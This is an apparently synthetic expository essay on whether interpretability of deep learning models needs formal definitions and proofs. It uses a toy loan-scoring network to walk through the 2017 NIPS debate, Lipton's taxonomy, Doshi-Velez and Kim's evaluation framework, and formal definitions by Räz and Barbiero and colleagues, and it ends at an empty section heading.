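# Formal definitions, proofs and practical transparency in the interpretability of deep learning models

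## The dispute and the terms it uses

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. It gets most attention in deep learning, where models recognise speech and images very well but even their builders have little idea how. Researchers disagree about whether "interpretability" needs a formal definition, meaning one precise enough that whether a model meets it is a mathematical question. They also disagree about whether mathematical proofs about a network make it any more transparent to the loan officers, doctors and patients who rely on it. The practical question underlying both disagreements is when people have good reason to trust a model that learned its behaviour from data.

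A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights start out random, and a training program, not a programmer, adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples.

Suppose a bank trains a tiny network on its past loans. The inputs are three features of an applicant: income *i* and debt *d*, both in thousands of dollars, and the number *p* of late payments in the past two years. The network computes two intermediate values and then a score:

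h₁ = max(0, i − d)

h₂ = max(0, d + 10p − 30)

s = h₁ − 2h₂ − 20

The bank lends when s is zero or more. For an applicant who earns 50, owes 35 and has paid late twice, h₁ is 15 and h₂ is 25. Her score s is 15 − 50 − 20 = −55, so the bank turns her down.

Eleven numbers define this network, counting the zeros and ones, and with some patience a reader can work out what they do. The value h₁ is the amount by which income exceeds debt, and h₂ is a penalty that begins only once debt and late payments together pass a threshold. Real networks are far too big to read this way. The phrase "a black box with 500 million knobs", in which the knobs are the weights, comes from an interview with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*. Someone who has all the weights can reproduce every output exactly and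 still not know what pattern in the data the network has picked up. Quartz's *AI is now so complex its creators can't trust why it makes decisions* gives the example of a Google image model that generated pictures of dumbbells, each with a small disembodied arm attached. The pictures make this pattern obvious, but it would be very hard to find in a table of weights.

### Readable models and explanations added later

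The bank could choose a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that its decision rule is explicit and small enough to read. One example is a short decision tree: refuse if debt is above 30, and otherwise lend if income is at least 45. Or the bank could keep its network and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account, produced after training, of a model that wasn't built to be understood. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions. Five years later, the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that review papers had "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model, and reports that its own writers had trouble following the literature. The confusion matters because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly,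 while the tree's explanation is the rule that produced the decision.

One common kind is feature attribution, which rates how important each input feature is to an output. A crude method sets a feature to zero and records how much the network's score changes. For the refused applicant, this gives debt −85 points, late payments −40 and income +15.

Other researchers study the inner workings. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Its practitioners often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a part of the network's computation that they believe produces it. In the bank's network, h₂ and the weights on either side of it form the circuit for the penalty. In a large network, researchers have to search for the circuit. Quartz reported that Maithra Raghu of Google examined which neurons were active when a network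 processed images of birds. She identified which ones responded to the bird and which to the tree bark behind it, then switched the bark neurons off.

Each of these accounts is faithful if it agrees with what the model actually computes. Suppose the bank's letter to the applicant reads "every late payment lowers your score". That is true for her but false for someone with no debt, because h₂ stays at zero until the fourth late payment. A printout of the eleven weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to her. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, therefore ask for predictive accuracy and relevancy as well as descriptive accuracy, their near-equivalent of faithfulness. They judge relevancy relative to a human audience.

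### Definition, criterion, proof

People who want to make interpretability rigorous may be asking for a definition of it, a criterion for telling correct explanations from incorrect ones, or a proof that a model has some property. People often treat these as the same thing in the debate, but the bank could have any one of them without the other two.

A formal definition of interpretability determines which models count as interpretable. The bank might stipulate that a model is interpretable if some decision tree with at most ten leaves, each split testing one feature, gives the same decision for every applicant. The bank's network does not meet this definition. Among applicants with no late payments and debt below 30, the bank lends exactly when income exceeds debt by 20 or more. A tree can only approximate that slanted boundary in steps, and ten leaves do not allow enough steps to match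 it. But a tree that lends to everybody in debt and refuses everybody else has only two leaves, so it meets the definition. The definition would not stop the bank from using that tree or help a clerk decide what to tell the people it turned away.

A criterion for a correct explanation applies to accounts of a model's decision, however opaque the model is. Under one candidate criterion, a list of features correctly explains a refusal if the model's output is a refusal for everyone with the same values of those features, whatever their other features are. Researchers call such a list a sufficient reason. Income and debt are a sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal, because her score would still be −15 with no late payments, and each late payment only lowers it. This explanation therefore leaves out late payments, although the attribution method assigned them 40 points. Both accounts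 are accurate, but they answer different questions, and the bank can't determine which belongs in the letter until someone chooses a criterion. The criterion would be just as exact for a network with millions of weights, but the bank might have no practical way to check whether its letters met it.

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the property that the model is supposed to have. A regulator might demand that a higher income never hurts an applicant. Here the proof is that income affects the score only through h₁, which never falls as income rises and which counts in the applicant's favour. The result is a guarantee, a statement proved for every input in a stated set or, in other cases, for a stated distribution of inputs. It covers even applicants who appeared in no test. When a network is too large to analyse by hand, programs called verifiers attempt the proof.

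The proof is valid whether or not anyone considers the network interpretable. It does not explain why the applicant was refused. It covers only income, so a network that treats debt absurdly could satisfy the same specification.

### The 2017 debate

On December 7, 2017, a symposium in Long Beach, California, held a public debate on whether interpretability is necessary. The symposium was part of NIPS, the largest annual conference in the field, since renamed NeurIPS. In the announcement, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organisers argued that black-box models would not suffice for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need ways to understand "their rare but costly mistakes". They also promised a moderated debate with arguments on each side. NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three participants. *NIPS 2017*, a collection of recordings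 from the meeting by the GitHub user hindupuravinash (2017), adds a fourth, Kilian Weinberger.

The proposition was that interpretability is necessary in machine learning. Caruana, of Microsoft Research, argued for it, and LeCun argued against it. People who discussed the recording online afterwards remembered Caruana's main point as that some faults in a model can be found only if someone can read it. They remembered LeCun's as that testing is what matters in the end, since doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time before anyone knew how it worked.

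A case Caruana had presented earlier that year in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) supported his position. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict the risk that pneumonia patients would die. A rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the hospital's records, patients with asthma did have a lower risk, because they had received extra care. Caruana and colleagues, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, inferred that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", since they were trained on the same data, but nobody could have found the rule by inspecting those networks. The rule would have improved a model's accuracy on further records from the same hospital, which reflected the same extra care, but using the model's predictions to decide who got that care would have been dangerous.

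In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, an abstract for a later talk, Caruana acknowledged that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible. This limits the accuracy of the models a hospital can safely use if its staff must be able to understand, validate and edit them.

The opposing view has considerable merit. *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017), a blog post written eleven days after the debate, attributes it to Bau's physician friends, who are used to clinical trials. Many of them regard a rigorous test as the ultimate proof that something is useful, regardless of any theory about why. LeCun made a similar point in a separate exchange at the same conference, after the researcher Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning to alchemy. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called understanding "a good thing" but added that in the history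 of technology the working artefact has almost always come before the theory.

Bau, who planned to write his dissertation on the question, gave two reasons why tests are not enough. The first is that a system that responds to a thousand bits of input has 2^1000 possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no set of tests can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But tests can measure a model's error rate without covering most inputs. A random sample of ten thousand applicants is enough to estimate it to within about a percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence, no matter how many possible applicants there are. The sample may still entirely miss a rare and disastrous error, which is what the symposium's organisers worried about with cars.

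His other reason is stronger: a sample describes the world only for as long as the world stays the same. The asthma case fits this well, though there the model's own use would have changed the world by taking the extra care away. LeCun's medical comparison doesn't fully answer this point, because a drug trial gives patients the drug and records what happens to them, whereas the pneumonia models had only been tested on old records. A real trial, with doctors acting on the predictions, might well have exposed the asthma rule, but it would have harmed patients with asthma. Reading the rule does much less harm. That advantage mostly disappears when mistakes do little damage and new data is easy to get, as when a program learns to play Go. Bau granted that tests are enough for a small and unchanging set of situations.

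Another version of the sceptical case relies less on testing. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* presents the argument of David Weinberger, a Harvard researcher (not the Weinberger of the debate), and groups LeCun with him. Weinberger argues that making a model simple enough for people to follow throws away the complexity that made it useful. He thinks society should instead decide what a system ought to optimise, such as speed or safety in a self-driving car, and hold companies to that. This argument against explanations is compatible with proofs, because a public decision about what a car must never do can form the basis of a specification.

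### What the users want

At the same symposium, Lipton (2017) criticised both camps in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* for not defining what they meant. The title quotes an imagined type of researcher who insists that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless they learn the reasons for it. Lipton complained that few people in machine learning had asked the doctors. He wanted to know what exactly doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether any model could supply it. He too used loans as an example, arguing that if the public demanded that whoever decides on a loan understand what a loan is, no interpretation technique could help, because a model trained on past examples has no such understanding for a technique to uncover.

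Lipton also showed that a model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is interpretable in the sense of being simple. With post-hoc help, it may also be interpretable in the sense of coming with verbal reasons. If the word means showing which processes in the world the prediction depends on, a linear model is "decidedly not" interpretable. Lipton thought the answers were nearly the reverse for a human decision-maker. When people asked why machines should explain themselves if humans can't, he replied that humans give reasons all the time.

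Lipton based his account of neglected users on his own experience and had no survey to support it. He did support it with an example from European data protection law. Lawyers were still disputing whether the General Data Protection Regulation creates a "right to explanation" at all, while machine-learning papers invoked the right in passing and cited a single article for it.

Some users can say what they need from an explanation. Kiri Wagstaff, who worked on software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that picks out interesting images from space, told Quartz that a recommendation alone leaves a scientist unsure whether the software responded to an object's colour, its shape, or the way the objects were arranged. A feature attribution might answer that question. It would help less in the hospital example that Hanna Wallach of Microsoft gave in the same article, where it isn't clear whether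 the doctor or some new kind of overseer needs the explanation. Wallach considered defining interpretability one of the field's biggest challenges, and thought researchers would have to approach it indirectly, by testing how people use and misunderstand these systems.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. The first question is therefore whether anyone can define the word in a way that others would accept, and the second is whether that definition would help anyone build or choose a better model. A third is what proofs add for someone who already has good test results. The last is whether each of these efforts serves the refused applicant, the bank, the regulator, or mainly the researchers.

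## Arguments for and against defining interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, written a year before the Long Beach debate, Lipton found that few of the papers he read that called models interpretable defined the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the word was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it was ill-defined, because authors wanted interpretability for different reasons and applied the word to different properties of models.

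### One word for several properties

Many authors wanted interpretability so that people could trust models, but trust has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough test score provides it, and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they also fail, but they still need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy. Other authors hoped models would give clues about causes, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. Some wanted assurance that a model would work in conditions unlike its training data, or wanted information beyond the prediction itself, such as similar past cases to compare with a diagnosis. Others wanted to check that decisions were fair.

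Lipton divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the input and weights to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we can prove things about how it learns, such as that training always reaches one solution. He treated post-hoc explanation separately because it can be useful without revealing how the model works.

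The bank's small network is simulatable, because a clerk can work out a score by hand, and decomposable, because h₁ and h₂ both have plain descriptions. It lacks algorithmic transparency, because training it again from other random weights might not produce the same eleven numbers. A linear model with five thousand features has algorithmic transparency, because its training has a provable solution, but it is not simulatable, because no clerk could work through a prediction in a working day. A decision tree with thousands of leaves is harder to classify. Each applicant follows a single short path, so any one decision is easy to reproduce, but nobody could take in the whole tree.

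Lipton disputed the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, and its weights then lose their intuitive meaning. Even weights that look ordinary can mislead. For example, whether vaccination appears to raise or lower the risk of flu may depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

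The claim that a model is interpretable has no definite content until its author picks a property. This doesn't rule out defining the word, and Lipton wanted every such claim to fix a specific definition. *Why Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk by Doshi-Velez, says that asking for interpretability is as vague as asking for good predictions. Wanting good predictions is reasonable, but a statistician has to turn that wish into something like high average performance on test data or high sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a test detects). Good prediction is still a meaningful goal even though it has several such measures.

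### Explanations where the specification runs out

Lipton saw a common thread in the reasons people gave for wanting interpretability. The usual measures of a model require only its predictions and the right answers. People who have those measures still ask for interpretability, so they must care about something the measures leave out. His example was a hiring model, which should be ethical and legal as well as productive, although a training program typically can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

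People might also ask for explanations out of habit, and Lipton himself warned that demanding transparency could be a concession to "institutional biases against new methods". Even when a model's objective leaves out a real concern, he doesn't show that an explanation would address it. An applicant who suspects discrimination learns little from a letter that lists her income and debt, because a model can discriminate through features that look as neutral as those.

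Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sharpened the argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that people need explanations when nobody has completely formalised the problem by writing down everything the system ought to do. This differs from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure of a missile's position can quantify their uncertainty and calculate with it, but they can't do that for a hazard nobody has thought to list.

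Safety is one of their cases, since no one can list every way a complicated system might fail. Another is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Scientists face an extreme form of the problem, because they want knowledge but cannot fully state what knowledge is. Sometimes designers can state two goals exactly, such as privacy and accurate prediction, but still not know how much of one to give up for the other. By the same reasoning, nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, where a mistake does little harm, or from an aircraft collision-avoidance system that engineers have studied and used long enough to trust.

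If people want explanations because something remains unformalised, perhaps they should formalise that thing instead of defining interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that researchers had formalised some notions of fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both had flourished "without the need for interpretability". The bank could define fair lending as approving men and women at the same rate, and then count its approvals, even if nobody could understand its network.

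But such a definition protects only the groups it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that designers may write in protections for some groups and miss biases they never considered. People discovered gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words, only after they had built them. Similarly, the hospital could easily have written a specification against the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, but nobody had a reason to until somebody had seen the rule. Formalising the goal works well for concerns that people can already state, but they still need explanations to find the others.

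### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

If explanations are meant to address concerns that nobody has formalised, only empirical testing, not calculation, can show whether a formal definition of interpretability picks out the models that help with those concerns. Doshi-Velez and Kim described three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing their real task. The bank might have its loan officers review actual refusals with and without explanations, and count how many mistaken refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to also compare the explanations with ones people had written for the same purpose.

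Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that anyone can take part. In forward simulation, volunteers see an explanation and an applicant's details and predict what the network will decide. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the decision and say what would have to change to reverse it. For the refused applicant, a correct answer would be cutting her debt from 35 to 16 or raising her income to 105. Volunteers might also choose the better of two explanations.

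Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, without using human subjects. It is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the proxy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of explanations, provided that someone has tested it with people. For this testing, they imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Patterns in the table would show which tasks call for similar explanations. They guessed that the user's expertise and the time available would both matter, since someone at a bedside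 has to decide quickly while a scientist may have days. They admitted that the table would be expensive to fill, because every cell needs its own study in a real application.

### The case for dropping the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Beisbart and Räz summarise her argument in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), interpretability can help people justify the use of a model, deal with discrimination and combine a model's output with human judgement. But each of these goals can be described without mentioning interpretability, so researchers should pursue the goals rather than interpretability. She also finds the concept unclear. Defining interpretability as the possibility of understanding a model doesn't help much until someone says what understanding is.

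Some of the philosophical literature supports her. Emily Sullivan, whose work Beisbart and Räz discuss, argues that a network trained to recognise melanoma can teach scientists something about the disease even if they have little insight into the network, as long as they have good evidence of how it relates to the disease. If Sullivan is right, a dermatologist would do better to collect that evidence than to study the network's weights. Beisbart and Räz have disputed her conclusion elsewhere.

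They also offer two replies to Krishnan. The first is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is among the ultimate aims of science. They don't argue this strongly, and they concede that scientists try to understand only phenomena worth studying. A single bank's network is probably not such a phenomenon. Their better reply is that interpretability may be useful for many different ends, as money is. A shopper needs money to buy groceries even if it isn't on the shopping list.

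As this reply shows, Krishnan's argument overlooks that a goal may be easy to describe without interpretability but hard to achieve without it. The hospital could easily say that it wanted to treat the sickest patients first, but it needed a readable model to discover the asthma rule. The comparison with money goes too far, however, because money can buy almost anything, whereas Lipton's properties are not interchangeable. A proof that training always reaches the same solution does not help a bank explain to an applicant why it refused them. The reply therefore works for particular kinds of understanding put to particular uses, and each use needs its own evidence.

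Krishnan's advice looks sound for the applicant herself. Beisbart and Räz suspect that people in her position want the reasons that justify a decision more than a scientific account of how the network produced it. The bank can work on giving those reasons without settling what interpretability is, though Beisbart and Räz add that even giving reasons requires some explanation of the decision.

### Why simple models do not settle the matter

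Perhaps "interpretability" seems vague only because people apply it to enormous networks. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, tested this by starting with models that textbooks already call interpretable. He used the narrowest meaning he could find, which was how well people can grasp the function that a trained model computes. He set aside how training produced that function and whether it describes the world correctly.

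A linear model computes

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and β is a constant. If a late payment costs one applicant 20 points, it costs every applicant 20 points. Someone who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere.

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions R₁ to Rₘ and gives the same output cᵢ to everyone in region Rᵢ:

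f(x) = c₁·I(x ∈ R₁) + … + cₘ·I(x ∈ Rₘ)

I equals 1 for an applicant inside the region and 0 for anyone else. Knowing what happens in one region reveals nothing about the region next to it. People understand a tree from the top down, by following the splits.

Räz looked for a mathematical property that linear functions and small decision trees share and that might explain why people find both easy to understand, but he didn't find one. A small tree is generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and its output may rise and then fall as a feature increases. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, so a lending model that had to take both forms would make the same decision for every applicant.

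He then examined two more flexible models. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the results:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves can have almost any smooth shape, and a reader can plot them one at a time because no feature changes the effect of another. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use hinges such as max(0, x − t). These resemble h₁ and h₂ in the bank's network, except that each hinge depends on a single feature. MARS can multiply hinges together to let features interact, while each hinge stays simple.

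Räz drew four dimensions of interpretability from these cases: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear a single feature's effect may be, and how many features interact and how complicated their interactions are. These dimensions trade off against one another. The additive model allows complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions between simpler pieces. A small tree can be easy to read even when several features interact, because each step is a yes-or-no question.

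This makes a single definition difficult, because calling a model interpretable once it reaches a fixed threshold requires a rule for weighing the four dimensions into one measure. Räz doubts that a consistent rule exists. His mathematical argument is convincing, but he took the verdict that these models are interpretable largely from textbooks and computer scientists, and ran no tests with readers. Experiments like those Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed might still find suitable weights for one task and one group of users.

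Räz calls the variety "benign". Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods but can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, he thinks people can state clearly what they understand about a linear model or a tree, even if the two statements have little in common. He rejects Lipton's description of interpretability as ill-defined and Krishnan's view that researchers shouldn't pursue it for its own sake.

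In a 2023 book, Kevin Murphy makes the stronger claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) reject this claim in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* and include the user in their definition. One of their conditions for a model to be interpretable to a particular person is that the person can form a mental model that correctly predicts its outputs. This avoids the difficulty that Räz found, because the same person may be able to predict both a tree and a linear model even though the two functions have no useful property in common.

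The mathematical definition then leaves the user unspecified. Barbiero and colleagues assume that someone already knows which kinds of model the user can reason about, for example only linear ones, but finding that out takes psychological research. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) also makes interpretability relative to a person, whom it calls a judge, and concludes that overly restrictive definitions fail to capture the idea. Murphy is right if a universal definition has to classify the same models as interpretable for every user, but Barbiero and colleagues may be able to supply one if it can include the user as a variable.

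Philosophers have had a similar problem defining explanation. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, listed their attempts to find one best model, beginning with Carl Hempel's, in which an explanation is a logical deduction from laws. Later philosophers based their models on statistics, causes or unification, and eventually some made explanation depend on context. Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best model that leaves context out.

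### Definitions with a purpose

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the most developed recent case for definitions in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They complain that researchers in post-hoc explanation have invented methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Only about 11 per cent of the conference papers they surveyed contained a formal definition of the objective. Without one, they argue, nobody can tell whether a new method is better than an old one, and results don't accumulate.

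One of their examples is LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. The user has to choose how similar the inputs must be, and nobody has specified what that choice is supposed to mean. At the bank, the choice would change the estimated effect of a late payment. Among people with debts like the refused applicant's, each late payment lowers the score by 20 points. If the comparison extends to people with no debt, whose first three late payments don't affect the score, the same method gives a smaller estimate for the same network.

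Counterfactual explanations do better by Moshkovitz and colleagues' standard because they have an explicit aim, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. Anyone can check whether cutting the applicant's debt to 16 would get her the loan, and whether a smaller cut would have been enough. In this case it would, since any debt up to about 16.7 gets her the loan. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't suggest that this makes the explanation useful. An accurate counterfactual that requires someone to be younger doesn't help. They also don't insist on mathematics. A researcher's statement of the problem can include human judgements, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom.

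Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the field is too immature for foundations. On this view, many existing methods are broken or misleading, and researchers should discard them and explore instead of building theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. This is a good reply, because a bank can decide that its letters should tell people how to qualify for a loan before anyone has invented a method for writing them.

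Another objection is that improvised methods produce useful results sooner, whereas foundational work may take years. They reply that principles can guide better methods and prevent effort on dead ends, so the wait is worthwhile in the long run. They offer little evidence for this forecast. Most of the practitioners they surveyed reported that explanations had already helped them, as we would expect if the objection were right.

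The last objection to defining interpretability appeals to the history of deep learning, where working methods came first and the theory is still catching up. LeCun had made the same point about technology in general. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the analogy poor because deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the measurable improvement of predictive performance from one method to the next. Research on explanations has no such signal, so they expect more improvised methods to add to the confusion.

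Researchers who trained networks to recognise images didn't know why the networks worked, but they had agreed on a measure of success, which was fewer errors on images that the network hadn't seen. This history supports agreeing on a goal early, even though it also shows that engineers can make a lot of progress without understanding. It doesn't show that the goal has to be a formal definition of interpretability. Researchers could, for example, compare kinds of explanation by how many mistaken loan refusals each one helps loan officers catch.

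### How far the two sides disagree

Most people who argue against defining interpretability object to a single definition for every model and every reader. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead want a separate definition for each purpose, such as debugging or auditing, which is close to what the sceptics recommend. Lipton wanted researchers to move past the word "interpretability" and decide which definitions to work on, and Räz thinks researchers can state clear criteria for one class of models at a time.

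Some fields have begun to write their own definitions of interpretability. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition and assembles one for actuaries. It also describes a mathematical approach in which a researcher looks for the most accurate model that satisfies certain constraints, such as using few features. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings, which includes access to the model, published code and the possibility of retraining it. If the bank kept its eleven weights secret, its network might satisfy an actuary's constraints but not the physics definition. The two definitions wouldn't contradict each other, because actuaries and physicists need different things.

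Krishnan's disagreement with the supporters of definition persists even when people can state a purpose precisely, because she can then ask why they don't just test the model for that purpose and ignore interpretability. Sometimes they should. Monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls as some feature rises, appears among the interpretability constraints in the insurance paper, but the regulator required it of the bank for income without needing to call the network interpretable. Debugging is different, because its purpose is to find faults that nobody has specified yet. For debugging, a definition can at least specify what the engineer should be able to do with an explanation, such as predict the model's output on a new case.

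Stating the purpose also gives other people grounds to object. An absurd tree with two leaves met the bank's ten-leaf definition. The definition worked if its purpose was to let clerks predict the model's decisions, since any clerk could predict that tree, but it is only a start if the purpose was to help the bank notice bad lending rules, because somebody still has to read the tree.

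## Three mathematical definitions of an interpretable model

Researchers have proposed three mathematical definitions of an interpretable model. The first depends on whether a person can predict the model's outputs, the second on how much computation it takes to answer questions about the model's decisions, and the third on whether someone can describe every part of the model and show that the descriptions are true.

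### Agreement with a user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the model and the user reach the same conclusions from the same inputs. The model is a function m, and the user's own way of reaching a conclusion is a function h. Since the two may not share a vocabulary, a translation t turns the model's inputs and outputs into terms the user knows. The model is interpretable to that user under that translation if

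t(m(x)) = h(t(x))

for every input x. In other words, running the model and translating its answer has to give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. The technical name for this condition is inference equivariance.

Their example is an unknown model that receives two numbers about a picture of a digit and returns a third.

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
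| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero that isn't red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one that isn't red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the user translates X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and Y as "is even". For the zero that isn't red, the model returns 1, which translates as "even". The user can also translate the inputs as "not a one, not red" and conclude that the digit is a zero, which she knows is even. The two answers agree for this picture and for the other two in the table. But the definition covers every input, and the table doesn't include a red one. A model that matched all three rows would still fail the definition if it returned 1, meaning "even", for a picture of a red one.

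Under this definition, a model is interpretable to some people and not to others. Suppose a clerk believes that the bank lends whenever income exceeds debt by at least 20. She will correctly predict the network's decision for anyone whose debt, plus ten for each late payment, is no more than 30, because the penalty h₂ is zero for those applicants. She will be wrong about some of the others. Barbiero and colleagues consider such a model partially interpretable and treat interpretability as a matter of degree. The degree depends on whether we count possible inputs or actual applicants. The clerk's rule might cover a small share of the possible combinations of income, debt and late payments but most of the people who apply.

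Post-hoc explanations have to meet a second requirement. If the bank explains its network with a small decision tree fitted to the network's decisions, the tree's outputs have to match the network's, in addition to the clerk's answers matching the tree's outputs.

Checking agreement completely requires a table with a row for every possible input, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows. A 10-by-10 picture with black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

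People usually think about pictures in concepts such as "red" and "round" rather than pixel by pixel, and Barbiero and colleagues use concepts to shrink the table. They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that fit every description, and the descriptions are all those that fit every object. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum" (one) is not, because a red zero is not a one.

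Their main theorem applies to a model whose output depends on its D features only through K concepts, where K is smaller than D. If the concepts keep all the information the task needs and the translation is sound, the user only has to check combinations of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 combinations, and each one covers every picture that shares it. The theorem also states the converse, that any check that takes less work than going through the full table requires concepts like these. But the proof of the converse counts rows in a table, and there are other ways to check. For example, if the model and the user both add up weighted features, comparing their weights is enough.

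The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,024 rows cover only the step from concepts to output. Somebody still has to establish that the model detects "red" in the same pictures as the user does, which again involves 10^30 pictures. In practice, researchers train the model's concepts to match people's labels for a sample of inputs. A match can be good evidence that the model and the user agree, but it doesn't check every input.

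### Translations that do the model's work

The basic equation does not limit how much computation the translation t can do. Suppose t takes an applicant's file, runs the bank's network on it and outputs "lend" or "refuse", and the user's inference h is to repeat that word. The two sides of the equation then match for every applicant, so by this definition any network is interpretable to anyone who can read.

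Barbiero and colleagues accept that, under their definition, any function is interpretable in principle, although not every user will understand it easily. Causal abstraction, a related method for matching a network to a simpler algorithm, has a similar problem.

Requiring a sound translation doesn't remove the difficulty. "Would get a loan from this bank" is a valid concept because it picks out a definite set of applicants. If it is a model's only concept, the model's table has two rows, and a user who checked both would learn nothing about lending. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that words keep their usual meanings. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose concept labelled "unum" responds to zeros and whose concept labelled "nulla" responds to ones. A translation that swaps the two makes every prediction agree, even though the labels would mislead anyone who knew Latin. Barbiero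 and colleagues conclude that the designer needs extra information to choose between translations.

In their later paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues described a user's ability to predict outputs as "essential (but not enough)". They also required that the model keep only the information the task needs, that its concepts mean what the user means by them, and that it have a form the user can reason about. Under these requirements, a decision tree isn't interpretable if its splits test individual pixels.

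They illustrate the condition about form with exclusive-or, which returns yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't represent it. In any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but exclusive-or needs low scores for the first pair and high scores for the second, so the totals can't match. A researcher who can also reason about hinges could write it as x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the same model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

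Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turned these ideas into tests for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model's score for a concept has to rise whenever the user would say that an object has more of it, so enlarging an apple must raise the model's score for size. The output must stay the same if no concept changes, as when somebody turns the apple upside down. Finally, the output has to depend on the concepts in a way that the user can follow. For a user who thinks linearly, the test is

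f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every shift δ. A straight line passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the right-hand side comes to c² + δ².

The test of concepts is the best answer to the objection about translations. Suppose a loan officer has her own opinion of which applicants are more creditworthy. She can compare her ranking with the model's, and a "creditworthiness" concept that merely repeats the network's verdict will fail the test wherever the rankings differ. The test doesn't help with a concept she has no independent opinion about, such as "approved by this bank", so the definition excludes empty translations only where the user already has concepts of her own.

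### The cost of answering questions

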